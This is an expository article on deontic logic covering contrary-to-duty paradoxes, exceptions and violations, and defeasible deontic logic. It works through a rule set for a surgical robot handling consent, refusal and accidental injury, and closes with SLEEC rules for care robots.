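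Some logicians instead give up the principle that whatever follows logically from an obligation is also obligatory. A duty to kill gently then no longer implies a duty to kill, but a duty to wash and dry a patient no longer implies a duty to wash him either. These logicians need a weaker principle that restores the harmless inferences.

The ban already implies "it ought to be that, if Smith kills Jones, he does so gently", or O(*k* → *g*), so rewriting line 2 this way adds nothing. Smith does not kill Jones in any acceptable world, so every statement that begins "if Smith kills Jones" is true in all of them. For the same reason, the ban also implies that it ought to be that, if Smith kills Jones, he does so as cruelly as he can.

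### The surgeon

Suppose the rules are "do not cut people" and "if you cut someone, cut cleanly", and a surgeon cuts a patient who has consented. Cutting cleanly entails cutting, so the surgeon ought to cut, which contradicts the ban. The derivation is the same as Forrester's, but the fault here is a false premise. The patient's consent has defeated the ban, so "the surgeon ought not to cut" is false, whereas "Smith ought not to kill Jones" remains true throughout Forrester's case.

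The surgeon's case is an exception, so operating breaks no rule, whereas Smith's is a violation. If a robot's software treated both as exceptions, a gentle killing would break no rule. If it treated both as violations, every incision would trigger the duties that follow a wrongful injury, such as calling for help and stopping, even with the patient's abdomen open.

The two cases differ in consent, which appears in neither of the surgeon's two rules. The rule about cutting cleanly does not separate them, because even a surgeon who wrongly operates on someone who has refused should cut cleanly.

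Consent is difficult to add to the standard system as an exception to the general ban on cutting. The rule "if the patient consents, cutting is permitted" contradicts the ban as soon as a patient consents. A programmer could narrow the ban to "if the patient has not consented, do not cut", but it would then apply only once the robot has established that there is no consent. When the robot doesn't know whether the patient has consented, no ban follows, which is the wrong default for surgery.

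### Four sentences about a bruise

Roderick Chisholm had found a related paradox in 1963, using a man who ought to help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, ought not to tell them if he doesn't, and doesn't go. A version with an injury might concern a robot washing a care-home resident at night:

1. The robot ought not to bruise the resident.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot does not bruise her, it does not call the nurse.
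3. If the robot bruises her, it ought to call the nurse.
4. The robot bruises her.

The duty to call the nurse is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies because the robot has broken another obligation. The four sentences are clearly consistent, and none follows from the others. Every translation into the standard system loses one of these properties. In the table, *b* means that the robot bruises the resident and *n* means that it calls the nurse.

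| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| O(¬*b* → ¬*n*) | *b* → O*n* | The robot ought to call the nurse and ought not to |
| O(¬*b* → ¬*n*) | O(*b* → *n*) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| ¬*b* → O¬*n* | *b* → O*n* | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |

The contradiction in the top row comes from combining two natural ways of reasoning. Factual detachment derives a duty from a fact: the robot has bruised her, so it ought to call the nurse. Deontic detachment derives a duty from another duty: the robot ought not to bruise her, so it ought not to call the nurse. Logicians have to restrict at least one of them.

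The loss of independence also matters in practice. If "it ought to be that, if the robot bruises her, it calls the nurse" follows from the ban on bruising, so does "it ought to be that, if the robot bruises her, it hides the bruise".

### The fence

Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot combined an exception with a contrary-to-duty obligation in a set of imaginary regulations for holiday cottages. Van der Torre and Tan (2013), in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations*, use this version:

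1. There should not be a fence around the cottage.
2. If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence.
3. If there is a fence, it should be white.
4. There is a white fence.

If there is a cliff, the owner's fence is an exception to the rule. Otherwise it is a violation, though a less serious one than a green fence would be. Similarly, an inspector who sees only a neat cut on someone's skin cannot tell whether it was lawful.

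Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), who write norms as answer set programs in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, object to merging the rule against fences and the rule that any fence must be white into "there may be a fence if it is white". They argue that this loses part of the original duty, because a white fence is better than one of another colour but still undesirable. In their example, a cottage by the sea may have a fence of any colour, so the exception cancels the rule about paint too. Somebody has to decide for each secondary duty whether the exception cancels it. For example, a patient's consent cancels the surgeon's duty to report an injury, but not the duty to cut cleanly.

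### When the more specific rule should lose

Programmers often settle conflicts between rules by letting the more specific rule override the more general one, so that "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". This works for genuine exceptions. "If the patient has agreed to an operation, cut" is more specific than "do not cut", and it should override it. But "if you kill, kill gently" is also more specific than "do not kill". If it overrides the ban, the ban stops applying as soon as someone breaks it, and the violation is treated as an exception. Van der Torre and Tan warn that the specificity principle "may interfere with the violability of norms".

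Suppose a care home's rules forbid strapping residents into chairs, and its safety manual adds that anyone who does strap a resident in must use padded straps. A robot that always followed the more specific rule would mistake this instruction for permission to strap residents in.

An earlier paper, *Cancelling and overshadowing* (van der Torre and Tan, 1995), distinguishes duties that another rule cancels from duties that a violation overshadows. In the fence example, the cliff cancels the duty to have no fence. Having a fence where there is no cliff violates that duty but only overshadows it, so the duty remains in force while attention turns to how the fence should be painted.

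Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, gives a test for when one rule overrides another. All three conditions must hold, and the third comes from a 1995 paper by Tan and van der Torre:

1. Nobody can fulfil both duties.
2. The overriding rule applies to a narrower set of cases.
3. The overriding rule's condition can hold while people still fulfil the other duty.

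The test lets a conditional rule override a ban only when the rule's condition can be met without breaking the ban. The rule about agreed operations can override the ban on cutting, because a patient can agree to an operation and remain uncut. The rule about gentle killing cannot override the ban on killing, because it applies only when someone kills. "If you cut, cut cleanly" also rightly fails the test, since it applies only when someone breaks the ban on cutting.

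Software could run this test on a whole rulebook, but careless wording can make it give the wrong result. The rule "When the straps are out of the cupboard, fasten the padded ones" passes because staff can take out the straps without using them on anybody, so the test would let the rule override the ban.

Van der Torre and Tan presume that someone who has not done what a duty requires has violated it, unless a more specific rule overrides the duty. They do this to give criminals as few chances as possible to plead exceptional circumstances. They also separate circumstances, such as the cliff, from decisions, such as building a fence. An owner has violated a duty only if a better decision was available in the same circumstances. Building no fence would have been better than building one if there were no cliff, but worse if there were.

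For a surgical robot, the patient's consent would be a circumstance, and making the cut would be the robot's decision. But consent is less clearly outside the robot's control than a cliff is, because a robot that keeps asking may wear a patient down. If the robot could count consent obtained this way as a circumstance, it could create its own exceptions.

Van der Torre and Tan also distinguish cancelled duties from prima facie duties, which keep some force when something more important outweighs them. Someone who breaks a promise to prevent a disaster still had a reason to keep it. When a patient agrees to an incision, nothing remains of the duty not to cut, as with the fence by the cliff. A rescue robot that justifiably breaks a bystander's arm to reach a drowning child is closer to the promise-breaker, at least for those who think the bystander's right explains why someone owes her compensation.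 Van der Torre and Tan left open how to represent both kinds of duty in one system.

### Ranking the worlds

The most influential repair ranks worlds from better to worse instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. Bengt Hansson proposed it in 1969, and Lennart Åqvist later developed a family of systems based on it. A conditional obligation O(*q*/*p*) means that *q* happens in all the best worlds in which *p* happens. Smith kills nobody in the best worlds overall, and in the best worlds in which he kills Jones, he does it gently. Both statements can be true without implying a duty to kill.

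This approach gives up factual detachment, so no actual duty follows from "given that Smith kills Jones, he ought to do it gently" and "Smith kills Jones". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's current *Deontic Logic* entry asks what such conditionals are for if nobody can ever detach a duty from them. A common compromise allows detachment once the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. This works for the care robot, which has an actual duty to call the nurse as soon as the bruise exists. It works less well for Smith, because the killing isn't settled while he can still stop, and once Jones is dead, Smith can no longer kill him gently.

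Ranking the worlds also gives strange results for exceptions. Suppose the rules are "do not cut" and "if a patient has agreed to an urgent operation, cut". Then nobody cuts in the best worlds overall, but the surgeon cuts in the best worlds where a patient has agreed to an urgent operation. If a patient had agreed in one of the best worlds overall, that world would also be one of the best worlds where a patient has agreed, so the surgeon would cut in it. Since nobody cuts in the best worlds overall, no patient agrees in them either, which implies that patients ought not to agree to urgent operations.

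For surgery, it sounds almost reasonable to conclude that the condition calling for an exception ought not to occur, because a world without appendicitis would be better. An example from the logician John Horty shows the error. From "do not eat with your fingers" and "if you are served asparagus, eat it with your fingers", it follows by the same reasoning that nobody ought to serve you asparagus. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception.

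The remedy, which goes back to *DefDiode* (Tan and van der Torre, 1995), is to rank worlds both by how good they are and by how normal they are. In Parent's version, a world does not count as breaking a general rule if a more specific rule overrides it there. A world with an agreed operation and a cut is then as good as a world with neither. To judge whether the general ban holds, Parent considers only the most normal worlds, so exceptions do not remove the ban. The proof that an overridden duty survives assumes that its exceptions are abnormal, which is a strange assumption for a surgical robot, since agreed operations are its routine work.

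### Ideal and actual duties

José Carmo and Andrew Jones published several versions of another repair between 1997 and 2022, which separates ideal obligations from actual ones. Ideal obligations depend on what the agent could have done. Actual obligations depend on what remains open given what has happened and what the agent has firmly decided. The robot that has bruised a resident had an ideal duty neither to bruise her nor to call the nurse, and now has an actual duty to call the nurse. If Smith has firmly decided to kill, he has an actual duty to kill gently, while his ideal duty not to kill still stands. The unfulfilled ideal duty shows that there has been a violation.

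The idea is attractive, but the axioms have caused problems. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, found a limited form of deontic explosion in the most recent version. His example concerns exam grades, but the argument applies equally to injuries. Suppose the possible outcomes, from best to worst, are no injury, a bruise, a cut and a fracture.

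1. If the outcome will be no injury or a bruise, it ought to be no injury.
2. If it will be a cut or a fracture, it ought to be a cut.
3. Adding an outcome that is already impossible changes nothing, so in both situations the outcome ought to be "no injury or a cut".
4. A duty that holds in two situations holds in the wider situation that covers both. If any of the four outcomes is possible, the outcome ought to be no injury or a cut.
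5. A duty survives when the options narrow, as long as someone can still fulfil it. If only a bruise, a cut or a fracture remains possible, the outcome still ought to be no injury or a cut.
6. No injury is now impossible, so the outcome ought to be a cut.

A robot that could no longer avoid injuring the resident would therefore have a duty to cut her, even if it could bruise her instead.

Kjos-Hanssen also showed that, with a finite number of possible worlds, the strongest version from 1997 allows only three cases: nothing is obligatory, only what is bound to happen anyway is obligatory, or exactly one world is forbidden and the only real duty is to avoid it. So nobody could use that version to forbid both a bruise and a fracture. He checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

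These results count more against the axioms that carry duties from one situation to another than against the distinction between ideal and actual duties. Kjos-Hanssen quotes Jaap Hage, who thought that reasoning about the ideal and about what to do in the real world were "hard to reconcile in one logic" unless separate parts of the logic handled each. Hage credited Carmo and Jones with combining the two in this way.

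### Rules as instructions

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took a different approach in 2000 with input/output logic, which treats norms as instructions that are neither true nor false. Each norm pairs a condition with a duty. The input is the facts, and the output is the duties whose conditions hold. A 2001 version also handles conflicts by keeping only the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with the facts. If the input is that Smith kills Jones, the ban on killing is excluded and the duty to be gentle remains.

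In the surgeon's case, the input is that the patient has agreed to an urgent operation. The ban on cutting and the duty to operate now conflict, so there are two largest consistent sets, one containing the ban and the other containing the duty. Somebody has to add a ranking that prefers the duty to operate. The ban then drops out for the surgeon as well as for Smith, so the remaining duties alone don't show which of the two people broke it.

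Input/output logic is good at deriving duties from facts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it is hard to combine with logics of knowledge and action. It is also unclear how to place one of its duties inside a larger statement, such as "the nurse believes that the robot must stop" or "the patient may make it obligatory to stop".

In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) attach two lists to each step of a proof. For the step to be valid, everything on the first list must follow from the available information, and nothing on the second may. Their opening example is the Jewish rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, small leather boxes containing scripture, unless it is night. To add the exception, they put "it is night" on the second list and leave the rest of the rule unchanged. For a ban on cutting, "the patient has consented" could go on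 the same list. The ban would then hold whenever the robot could not establish consent, which is the default a surgical robot needs.

To handle Forrester's paradox, Piazza and Sabatini also require every duty to be consistent with the facts. If Smith kills Jones, they can prove that he ought to do it gently. To prove that he ought not to kill, they must assume no facts about what he does. They cannot validly join the two conclusions, so no contradiction arises.

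The drawback is that the ban no longer appears once the killing is included among the facts. To detect a violation, a robot would have to work out what its duties were before it acted and compare them with what it did. That calculation should leave out the robot's own act but include the patient's consent, because if the robot left out both, it would record every agreed incision as a violation.

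## Defeasible deontic logic: a worked example of a cutting robot

Defeasible deontic logic handles exceptions and violations in one set of rules. If a patient consents, a stronger rule defeats the ban on injury. If no stronger rule applies and the robot cuts anyway, the ban stays in force and further duties follow.

The defeasible part comes from the philosopher Donald Nute. His *Defeasible reasoning* (1988) described conclusions that people draw by assuming a case is normal, and may have to retract when they learn that it isn't. It analysed this reasoning in the programming language Prolog. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* joined Nute's logic to deontic logic. In the combined logic, duties follow both from facts and from other duties, but only defeasibly. Guido Governatori, Antonino Rotolo and colleagues developed the family of systems that researchers now use for legal rules and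 robots. The example below follows the version in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012).

### Facts, rules and a ranking

A theory in this logic consists of facts, labelled rules, and a superiority relation, which specifies which rule overrides the other in particular pairs. Each rule has conditions, an arrow and a conclusion.

| Kind of rule | Arrow | Effect | Example |
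|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | → | The conclusion always follows | incision → injury |
| Defeasible | ⇒ | The conclusion follows unless something defeats it | signed form ⇒ consent |
| Defeater | ⇝ | Blocks the opposite conclusion but proves nothing | sedated when signing ⇝ no consent |
| Obligation | ⇒ᴼ | Creates a duty, defeasibly | refusal ⇒ᴼ do not injure |
| Permission | ⇒ᴾ | Creates a strong permission, defeasibly | consent ⇒ᴾ injure |

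The defeater in the table casts doubt on the signed form without showing that the patient objected. Defeaters can also block duties, and Governatori and colleagues found that defeaters used this way behave much like permission rules.

Only permission rules can list several permissions in order of preference, using the operator ⊙. For example, a surgical robot could have the rule "consent ⇒ᴾ keyhole ⊙ open". This rule would permit open surgery only if the logic had refuted the permission for keyhole surgery, for instance because a stronger rule forbids keyhole surgery through heavy scar tissue.

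An act is strongly permitted if the logic proves a permission from such a rule, and weakly permitted if the logic refutes the prohibition. Strong permission implies weak permission, but not vice versa. If a rule has "injury is permitted" among its conditions, only a strong permission satisfies that condition.

### Chains of duties

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced the operator ⊗ for duties that arise from violations. "Do not injure ⊗ give aid" means that the robot must not injure anyone, and if it does, it must give aid. Unlike in an ordinary "or", the order matters, because giving aid is only second best to not injuring.

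They derive such chains by merging rules. From "do not injure" and "if you have injured someone, give aid", their system produces the single norm "do not injure ⊗ give aid". They call the second duty a special kind of exception, which is confusing given the word's usual sense, but they agree that a violated duty stays in force. Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, showed that a substantial part of the logic of ⊗ translates into classical modal logic.

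Forrester's argument about the gentle murderer does not work under the 2012 rules. They contain only simple statements and their negations, and a duty to kill gently does not produce a duty to kill unless someone writes a rule deriving the second duty from the first.

The chain creates a more troubling problem when software checks for compliance. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. They treat a customer who ends up paying the 10% as having complied with the contract. That is reasonable for a late payment, but a robot that injures someone and then gives aid would also count as compliant, to a lower degree. A planner that looked only at whether the robot had complied might treat injuring someone as acceptable if first aid follows. It should check separately for a violation, by testing whether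 there is both a duty not to injure and an injury.

### How a proof runs

To find out whether an injury is forbidden, the software follows these steps:

1. Find an obligation rule for "do not injure" that applies, meaning that its plain conditions are all among the facts and the logic has already proved any duties or permissions it mentions.
2. List the attackers, which are all the rules for the opposite conclusion, "injure".
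3. Check each attacker. Ignore it if any of its conditions fails. If it applies, look for an applicable rule for "do not injure" that outranks it. Only an obligation rule can beat a permission or a defeater.
4. If no attacker survives, the injury is forbidden. If one survives, or the first step found no rule, the logic refutes the prohibition.

The procedure for deciding whether "injure" is permitted starts from an applicable rule that permits it. Only obligation rules for "do not injure" can attack that rule, because two permissions never conflict. Logicians write +∂ before what the logic proves and −∂ before what it refutes.

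The rule that defeats an attacking rule can be different from the one found in the first step, as long as both are on the same side. For a later duty in a chain, the first step also requires that each earlier duty be in force and unfulfilled.

The published definition treats an earlier duty as unfulfilled if the facts do not include its fulfilment. A robot with no facts about injuries would therefore acquire a duty to give aid. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026), which uses the logic to constrain a simulated robot arm, describes a safer reading, in which the next duty applies only once the facts show a violation. The example below avoids the problem by always including in the facts whether the robot has injured the patient.

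This reasoning is fast. Governatori and colleagues proved that the time needed to work out every duty and permission grows in proportion to the size of the theory (the number of rules plus the number of times statements occur in it). Once their algorithm settles a statement, it removes that statement from the rules, so the total work cannot exceed the number of occurrences. They built on Michael Maher's 2001 paper *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity*, which proved the same result for the logic without duties.

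These results cover rules about fixed statements such as "this patient consents". For a related logic, *Rethinking Defeasible Reasoning* (2020) proved that reasoning takes linear time for fixed statements but exponential time for arbitrary theories. Reasoning could therefore be much slower with rules that apply to any patient, instrument and body part.

Several programs carry out the procedure. SPINdle, which Ho-Pun Lam and Governatori published in 2009, takes a theory and lists what it has proved and refuted. *The architecture of a reasoning system for Defeasible Deontic Logic* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2023) describes another system. In *An ASP Implementation of Defeasible Deontic Logic* (2024), Governatori wrote the proof conditions as a program for an answer set solver, which searches for sets of conclusions that fit the rules. According to the notes that accompany the code,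 *Implementation of Defeasible Logic and Defeasible Deontic Logic in ASP (clingo)*, its deontic part handles chains of duties but accepts only defeasible rules, which is sufficient for the rules below.

### The rules for a cutting robot

| Label | Rule | In words |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | ⇒ᴼ ¬injure ⊗ aid ⊗ report | Do not injure. If you do, stop and give aid. If you don't do that, report the injury and compensate the patient. |
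| r2 | proper, consent ⇒ᴾ injure | You may injure the patient in the course of proper treatment with valid consent. |
| r3 | proper, urgent, incapable, interests ⇒ᴾ injure | You may injure a patient who lacks capacity if this is proper, urgent treatment in their best interests. |
| r4 | refusal ⇒ᴼ ¬injure | Do not injure a patient who has validly refused. |

The ranking is r2 > r1, r3 > r1, r4 > r2 and r4 > r3. Rules that agree, such as r1 and r4, need no ranking.

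"Injure" refers to one particular cut or other injury, and ¬ means "not". "Consent" and "refusal" each mean a valid decision that covers this injury and still stands. If a patient refused surgery in a document years ago but agrees to it today while she has capacity, the facts contain "consent" but not "refusal". Rule r3 is stricter than English law, which does not require treatment in a patient's best interests to be urgent. The set has four rules containing 13 occurrences of statements, so its size is 17 without any facts.

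### Five patients

The first patient has agreed to have her appendix removed. Before the cut, the facts are *proper*, *consent* and *¬injure*. The software first looks for a permission:

1. Both conditions of r2 are facts, so r2 applies.
2. The attackers are r1 and r4.
3. There is no refusal, so r4 does not apply. r1 has no conditions and always applies, but r2 outranks it.
4. The cut is strongly permitted.

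It then checks for a prohibition:

1. r1 applies.
2. The attackers are r2 and r3.
3. r3 does not apply, because its last three conditions are missing from the facts. r2 applies, and the only rule that outranks it is r4, which does not apply.
4. r2 survives, so the logic refutes the prohibition.

After the cut, *injure* replaces *¬injure* among the facts. The duty to give aid arises only if the robot has failed to fulfil a duty not to injure, and no such duty is in force. The robot has therefore violated no duty and does not have to give aid or make a report.

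The table gives the same two proofs for the other patients. The second and third are unconscious and bleeding internally. The fourth is under local anaesthetic and, halfway through the operation, tells the robot to stop. The fifth is having abdominal surgery when the robot's arm slips and cuts his forearm.

| Patient | Facts | Is the cut permitted? | Is it forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious | proper, urgent, incapable, interests, ¬injure | r3 applies. It beats r1, and r4 does not apply. **Yes.** | r1 applies. r2 does not apply, but r3 does and nothing applicable beats it. **No.** |
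| Unconscious, with an advance refusal | proper, urgent, incapable, interests, refusal, ¬injure | r3 applies and beats r1. r4 also applies, and nothing beats it. **No.** | r1 and r4 apply. r2 does not apply, and r4 beats r3. **Yes.** |
| Consent withdrawn, next cut | proper, consent, refusal, ¬injure | r2 applies and beats r1. r4 also applies, and nothing beats it. **No.** | r1 and r4 apply. r3 does not apply, and r4 beats r2. **Yes.** |
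| Injured by mistake | injure | Neither r2 nor r3 applies, because cutting the forearm was not proper treatment. **No.** | r1 applies, and neither attacker does. **Yes.** |

For the unconscious patient without a refusal, the robot may have no information about whether he once signed one. A rule does not apply when a fact it requires is missing, so an unknown refusal does not stop the operation. For the first patient, missing consent would have kept r2 from applying and left the ban in place. The robot therefore waits for evidence of consent but not for proof that there is no refusal, which is roughly the position in English law. However, the rules only permit the rescue, so a robot that left the man to bleed would break none of them. Changing the arrow in r3 from permission to obligation would create a duty to operate.

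The result for the patient with the advance refusal depends on the ranking r4 > r3. Without it, r3 and r4 would block each other. The logic would refute both the permission and the prohibition, so operating against her refusal would be weakly permitted. With the ranking, the robot obeys the prohibition by not cutting, and the chain goes no further. If it cut her anyway, r1 would produce a duty to give aid, even though r3 outranks r1, because r4 defeats r3.

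In the withdrawal case, the software has failed to delete the old consent, but the result is still right because r4 outranks r2. If the software had deleted it, r2 would not apply and r1 alone would forbid the next cut.

The robot must test each cut separately because these rules contain no times. The first incision was lawful when the robot made it. If the software kept *injure* from that incision and then added *refusal*, it would find both an injury and a ban on injury, and would treat the earlier, lawful incision as a violation. Governatori, Rotolo and Giovanni Sartor published a version of the logic with times in 2005.

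For the man with the cut forearm, the ban is in force and the facts include an injury, so the robot has violated the ban and r1 produces a duty to stop and give aid. The facts do not yet include aid, so under the published definition the duty to report and compensate also comes into force. Once the robot gives aid, it fulfills the duty to aid, and the duty to report and compensate disappears.

That result is wrong. Someone whom a robot injures by mistake should not lose his compensation because the robot bandaged him promptly. The third duty in a chain applies only if the second is broken, but here both duties should follow from the injury itself. Replacing the chain with two, "do not injure ⊗ give aid" and "do not injure ⊗ report and compensate", would fix this. The permissions r2 and r3 would have to outrank both chains, because if either were left unranked, a cut with full consent would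 be only weakly permitted. Waldner and colleagues have a similar pair of rules, one that only bans entering a grid cell and one that adds a duty to leave to the same ban, and they rank their permission above both.

These conclusions depend on the facts entered. If a clerk had entered *consent* for the wrong patient, the logic would permit the operation and produce no duties afterwards. The violation would appear only when somebody corrected the entry and ran the proof again.

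### Consent as an element and as a defence

So far, consent has been a defence that permits an otherwise forbidden injury. A programmer could instead make lack of consent an element of the prohibition, with the single rule "no consent ⇒ᴼ do not injure". The table compares this rule with the pair "⇒ᴼ do not injure" and "consent ⇒ᴾ injure", where the second outranks the first.

| Facts | Lack of consent as an element | Consent as a defence |
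|---|---|---|
| consent | Weakly permitted | Strongly permitted |
| no consent | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| neither | Weakly permitted | Forbidden |

If the facts include neither *consent* nor *no consent*, the element rule does not apply, because its only condition is missing. Nothing else forbids the cut, so it is weakly permitted. If consent is instead treated as a defence, the permission does not apply without that fact, so the ban holds.

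A legal text does not always show which version to use. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 prohibits credit activities "if the person does not hold a licence". Read literally, this makes the lack of a licence an element, but Governatori and colleagues encode it as a general ban on credit activities, with the civil penalty after ⊗ and a stronger rule that permits licence holders to engage in them. The two versions give the same result when the software knows whether someone has a licence, but when it doesn't know, only the general ban forbids the activity.

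The danger of the element version depends on how the robot uses the result. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) describes a method that punishes a learning agent for an action only if the theorem prover can prove that the action is forbidden. With the element version, a surgical robot trained this way would not be punished for cutting patients whose consent was unknown. If a designer instead required a strong permission before every cut, a robot using the element version could never operate, even on a patient who had agreed.

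Adding a presumption can make the element version safe. The presumption is a defeasible rule that there is no consent, and it is overridden by a stronger defeasible rule that a properly completed form shows consent. When nothing is known about consent, the software then derives that there is none, and the cut is forbidden. This requires a version of the logic that can derive ordinary facts by rule, as the more recent versions can. It also puts the burden of proof in a rule that a later programmer might delete as redundant, so the defence version seems the better choice for a surgical robot.

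### Duties after a lawful injury

With only r1 to r4, the robot could remove the first patient's appendix and leave her abdomen open without breaking a rule. The chain in r1 produces a duty to give aid only after a violation, and her operation violated nothing. Closing the wound needs its own rule:

r5: open ⇒ᴼ close

The only condition of r5 is that the patient has an open wound. The rule applies whether or not the cut was lawful, so it covers both the appendix patient and the man with the cut forearm.

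Governatori and Rotolo's method of merging rules can remove such a duty. Suppose a programmer had written r5 as "if you have injured someone, close the wound". Merging it with the ban gives "do not injure ⊗ close the wound". If this norm replaces the two original rules, the duty to close no longer arises after a lawful operation, because it now depends on violating the ban. Merging is therefore safe only for duties that should arise solely from violations.

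The patient who withdrew consent presents a further problem. She has an open wound, so r5 requires the robot to close it. But stitches pierce the skin, and r4 forbids the robot to injure her. The logic does not detect this conflict unless somebody tells it that stitching is a form of injury. If she agreed beforehand to a plan for stopping safely, another rule can settle the matter:

r6: closing, plan ⇒ᴾ injure, with r6 > r1 and r6 > r4

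Rule r6 applies to each stitch and overrides both r1 and r4, so the stitch is strongly permitted. A new incision is not part of closing the wound, so r6 does not apply and the ban still holds.

Compensation for a justified injury also needs a separate rule. Take the rescue robot that breaks a bystander's arm to reach a drowning child. Suppose its designers have given it a permission for such cases that outranks r1. The chain is then silent, and the bystander gets nothing. Designers who think she should be paid can add this rule:

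r7: P injure, injure, bystander ⇒ᴼ compensate

The compensation rule applies when an injury was strongly permitted, the injury happened, and the injured person was a bystander. The robot's owner then has to pay, although nobody has violated any norm. A rule of the same form could require that a patient be given an explanation if they had privately agreed to an operation but nobody had asked them.

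Governatori's *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (2024) discusses a real dispute in which a permission would trigger new duties. In 2019, maritime law required the rescue ship Sea Watch 3 to help vessels in distress in the Mediterranean, but an Italian decree banned it from rescuing migrants in certain waters. In Governatori's account, maritime law also requires a ship that is permitted not to help to alert the authorities and keep clear. Suppose the conflict between the two norms leaves the ship weakly permitted not to help, and a weak permission is enough to trigger these further duties. The ship then breaks the law by staying to rescue people. If an unresolved conflict produces no permission, the ship may stay. An Italian court later held that maritime law prevailed.

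He proves that several standard ways of interpreting default rules produce no weak permission from such a conflict. One of them works out every consistent resolution of the conflict and keeps only what all the resolutions share. Here the ship must help in one resolution and must not help in the other, so neither weak permission appears in both. The 2012 logic does produce weak permissions from a conflict, but they do not trigger a rule such as r7, which requires a strong permission. This is a disadvantage for compensation, because if two badly ranked rules blocked each other and the robot injured someone, neither r1 nor r7 would entitle that person to compensation.

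### A ranking does not weigh

The superiority relation is a list of pairs of rules and contains no quantities, so r4 beats r3 whether the patient has refused a blood test or the amputation of a leg, and whether refusing would shorten her life by a day or by forty years. This is close to the law on valid refusals, which does not weigh the patient's decision against the benefit of treatment.

For injuries to bystanders, a fixed order is too crude. A robot might be justified in elbowing someone aside to save a child but not in crippling them, and a single permission ranked above r1 would allow both. The designers could write separate rules for different grades of injury and danger, but with three grades of each, somebody would have to decide nine cases before the robot is used. The logic would apply those decisions consistently, but it provides no way to check whether they are sensible.

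Weaker rules also cannot combine to defeat a stronger one. Suppose a patient has refused an operation, and five rules permit it because the cut is small, the benefit is large, the family agrees, and so on. If r4 outranks each of the five, it defeats them all, and adding more rules that rank below r4 does not change the result.

Before the logic is applied, somebody has to compare the likely benefits of an operation with its harms and with what is known of the patient's wishes. The fact *interests* in r3 records the result, which the logic takes as given. In an example about hiring quotas, Governatori and colleagues likewise first use the facts of the case to balance the competing claims, then write the result into a rule as an order of preference.

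The hospital also has to rank each new rule. Suppose it learns that a batch of scalpels is faulty and adds "recalled scalpel ⇒ᴼ do not injure" without ranking it against r2. For a consenting patient, the new rule blocks the permission to cut, but r2 also blocks the new prohibition. The cut is now weakly permitted, and a robot that refrains only from what is provably forbidden will cut with the faulty scalpel. If the hospital ranks the new rule above r2 but forgets r3, the robot will refuse to use the scalpel on consenting patients but still use it on unconscious ones.

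## Unless-rules, weak constraints and double effect

Anyone who adds a rule in defeasible deontic logic has to rank it against every rule it may conflict with, and few care-home managers would want to maintain that ranking. Researchers have tried other ways to write exceptions. SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express, state the exception inside the rule in nearly ordinary English. Answer set programs can attach a penalty to breaking each norm and search for the outcome with the lowest total penalty. The much older doctrine of double effect permits some harms that an agent foresees but does not intend. Surgery is an awkward case for it because the surgeon intends to cut the patient.

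### From principles to rules

Beverley Townsend and colleagues introduced SLEEC rules in 2022 with the example of a nursing-home robot. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them unless she is undressed. If she is undressed, it should explain why it won't open them, unless she is highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

Engineers work out such rules with lawyers, ethicists, users and other people the robot will affect. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the engineers first list what the robot can sense and do. The group then chooses the principles relevant to those abilities, such as respect for autonomy, and finds something measurable to stand for each. For example, a person's assent can stand for autonomy, and the robot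 can check for it with speech recognition. Sometimes a rule turns out to need a sensor that the robot lacks. If the group cannot find rules and abilities that fit together, Calinescu and colleagues think it should stop the project.

Each rule names an event and a response, sometimes with a time limit, and may have several "unless" clauses. A rule for a washing robot might be: when it is bath time, wash the resident, unless she pulls away, in which case stop and wait, unless she has a soiled wound, in which case fetch a carer. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate the curtain rule into classical logic with one statement for each case. The same method turns the washing rule into:

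- bath time ∧ ¬pulls away → wash
- bath time ∧ pulls away ∧ ¬soiled wound → stop and wait
- bath time ∧ pulls away ∧ soiled wound → fetch a carer

Only one of these can apply at a time, so the rule needs no ranking. Under this translation, if the resident has a soiled wound and does not pull away, the robot washes her. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues use, the robot follows the outermost "unless" clause whose condition is true, so it fetches a carer instead. The curtain rule does not reveal this difference, because the robot opens the curtains for a dressed and distressed resident either way. A nurse who approved the washing rule in English would have had only one of these meanings in mind, and the engineers should ask which.

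### A refusal and a smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the method with ALMI, a prototype robot that helps someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules concern emergencies:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When the person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless they do not assent, in which case do not call within 4 minutes.

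Suppose a woman falls and tells the robot not to call anyone, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by the third minute but must not call before the fourth. A model checker, software that searches through the possible sequences of events, found this conflict.

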